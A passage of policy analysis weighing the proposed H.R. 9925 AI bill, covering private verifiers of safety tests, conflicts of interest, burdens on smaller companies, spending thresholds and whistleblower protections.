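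A government agency may not know how to write a good test. NIST's detailed guidance on benchmarks is still a draft and has no thresholds. A flawed binding test could also do harm if companies trained their models to pass it and neglected other dangers. These are better arguments for revising government tests often than for leaving everything to developers. How much risk the public should accept is a political question, and a government can answer it even while scientists disagree about measurement.

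Supporters of private verifiers expect them to adapt faster than formal standards, which can take years to revise. Under H.R. 9925, a verifier must plan how to keep its methods up to date, and the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if they become obsolete. This advantage depends on having several good verifiers that can afford to disappoint a customer. There may be only a few large customers, so losing one could be expensive.

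The bill partly protects against this problem. It directs the Under Secretary to set rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and the government's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. If they were not, Congress would have to fix the system after companies had started to rely on it. Paying verifiers from a common fund, as some researchers propose for evaluators generally, would deal with the incentive more directly.

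Another objection is that early rules help large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) warns that differing state and federal rules would be costly and confusing, and calls for a single federal law that overrides the states. Companies with small legal teams would probably have the most trouble meeting those costs.

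H.R. 9925 limits the problem by reserving its heaviest duties for very large developers. These duties apply only to developers that exceed the thresholds for both AI spending and earnings, so a new company that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $3 billion would not need a verifier, however capable its model was. The exemption protects competition but reduces safety somewhat. Basing the duties on a model's capabilities would close this gap, but that would again require a test everyone could use.

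Early rules can also benefit large companies. H.R. 9925 requires frameworks to incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". The companies that publish the most detailed methods today are well placed to have theirs accepted, while a newcomer with a better but unfamiliar test might have to justify it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees are often the first to notice that a company's tests have become too easy, so protecting them would be one of the less burdensome ways to stop developers from writing lenient standards for themselves.

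If lawmakers wait for better science before setting a threshold, developers will keep releasing models in the meantime, using thresholds they chose themselves. Some people prefer to wait because a threshold fixed in law today might look absurd in a year, and a court might go on enforcing it.

Bullock's other reason to start early is that an agency can't build up technical staff and experience within the days or months of an emergency. A law could require developers to report incidents, keep test records and give evaluators access from its first day, since none of this depends on a settled threshold. It could also make each developer commit to its own numerical limits before testing a model and use them until officials publish better ones. The limits would differ between companies and some would be too generous, but an evaluator could at least check whether a model had exceeded them.
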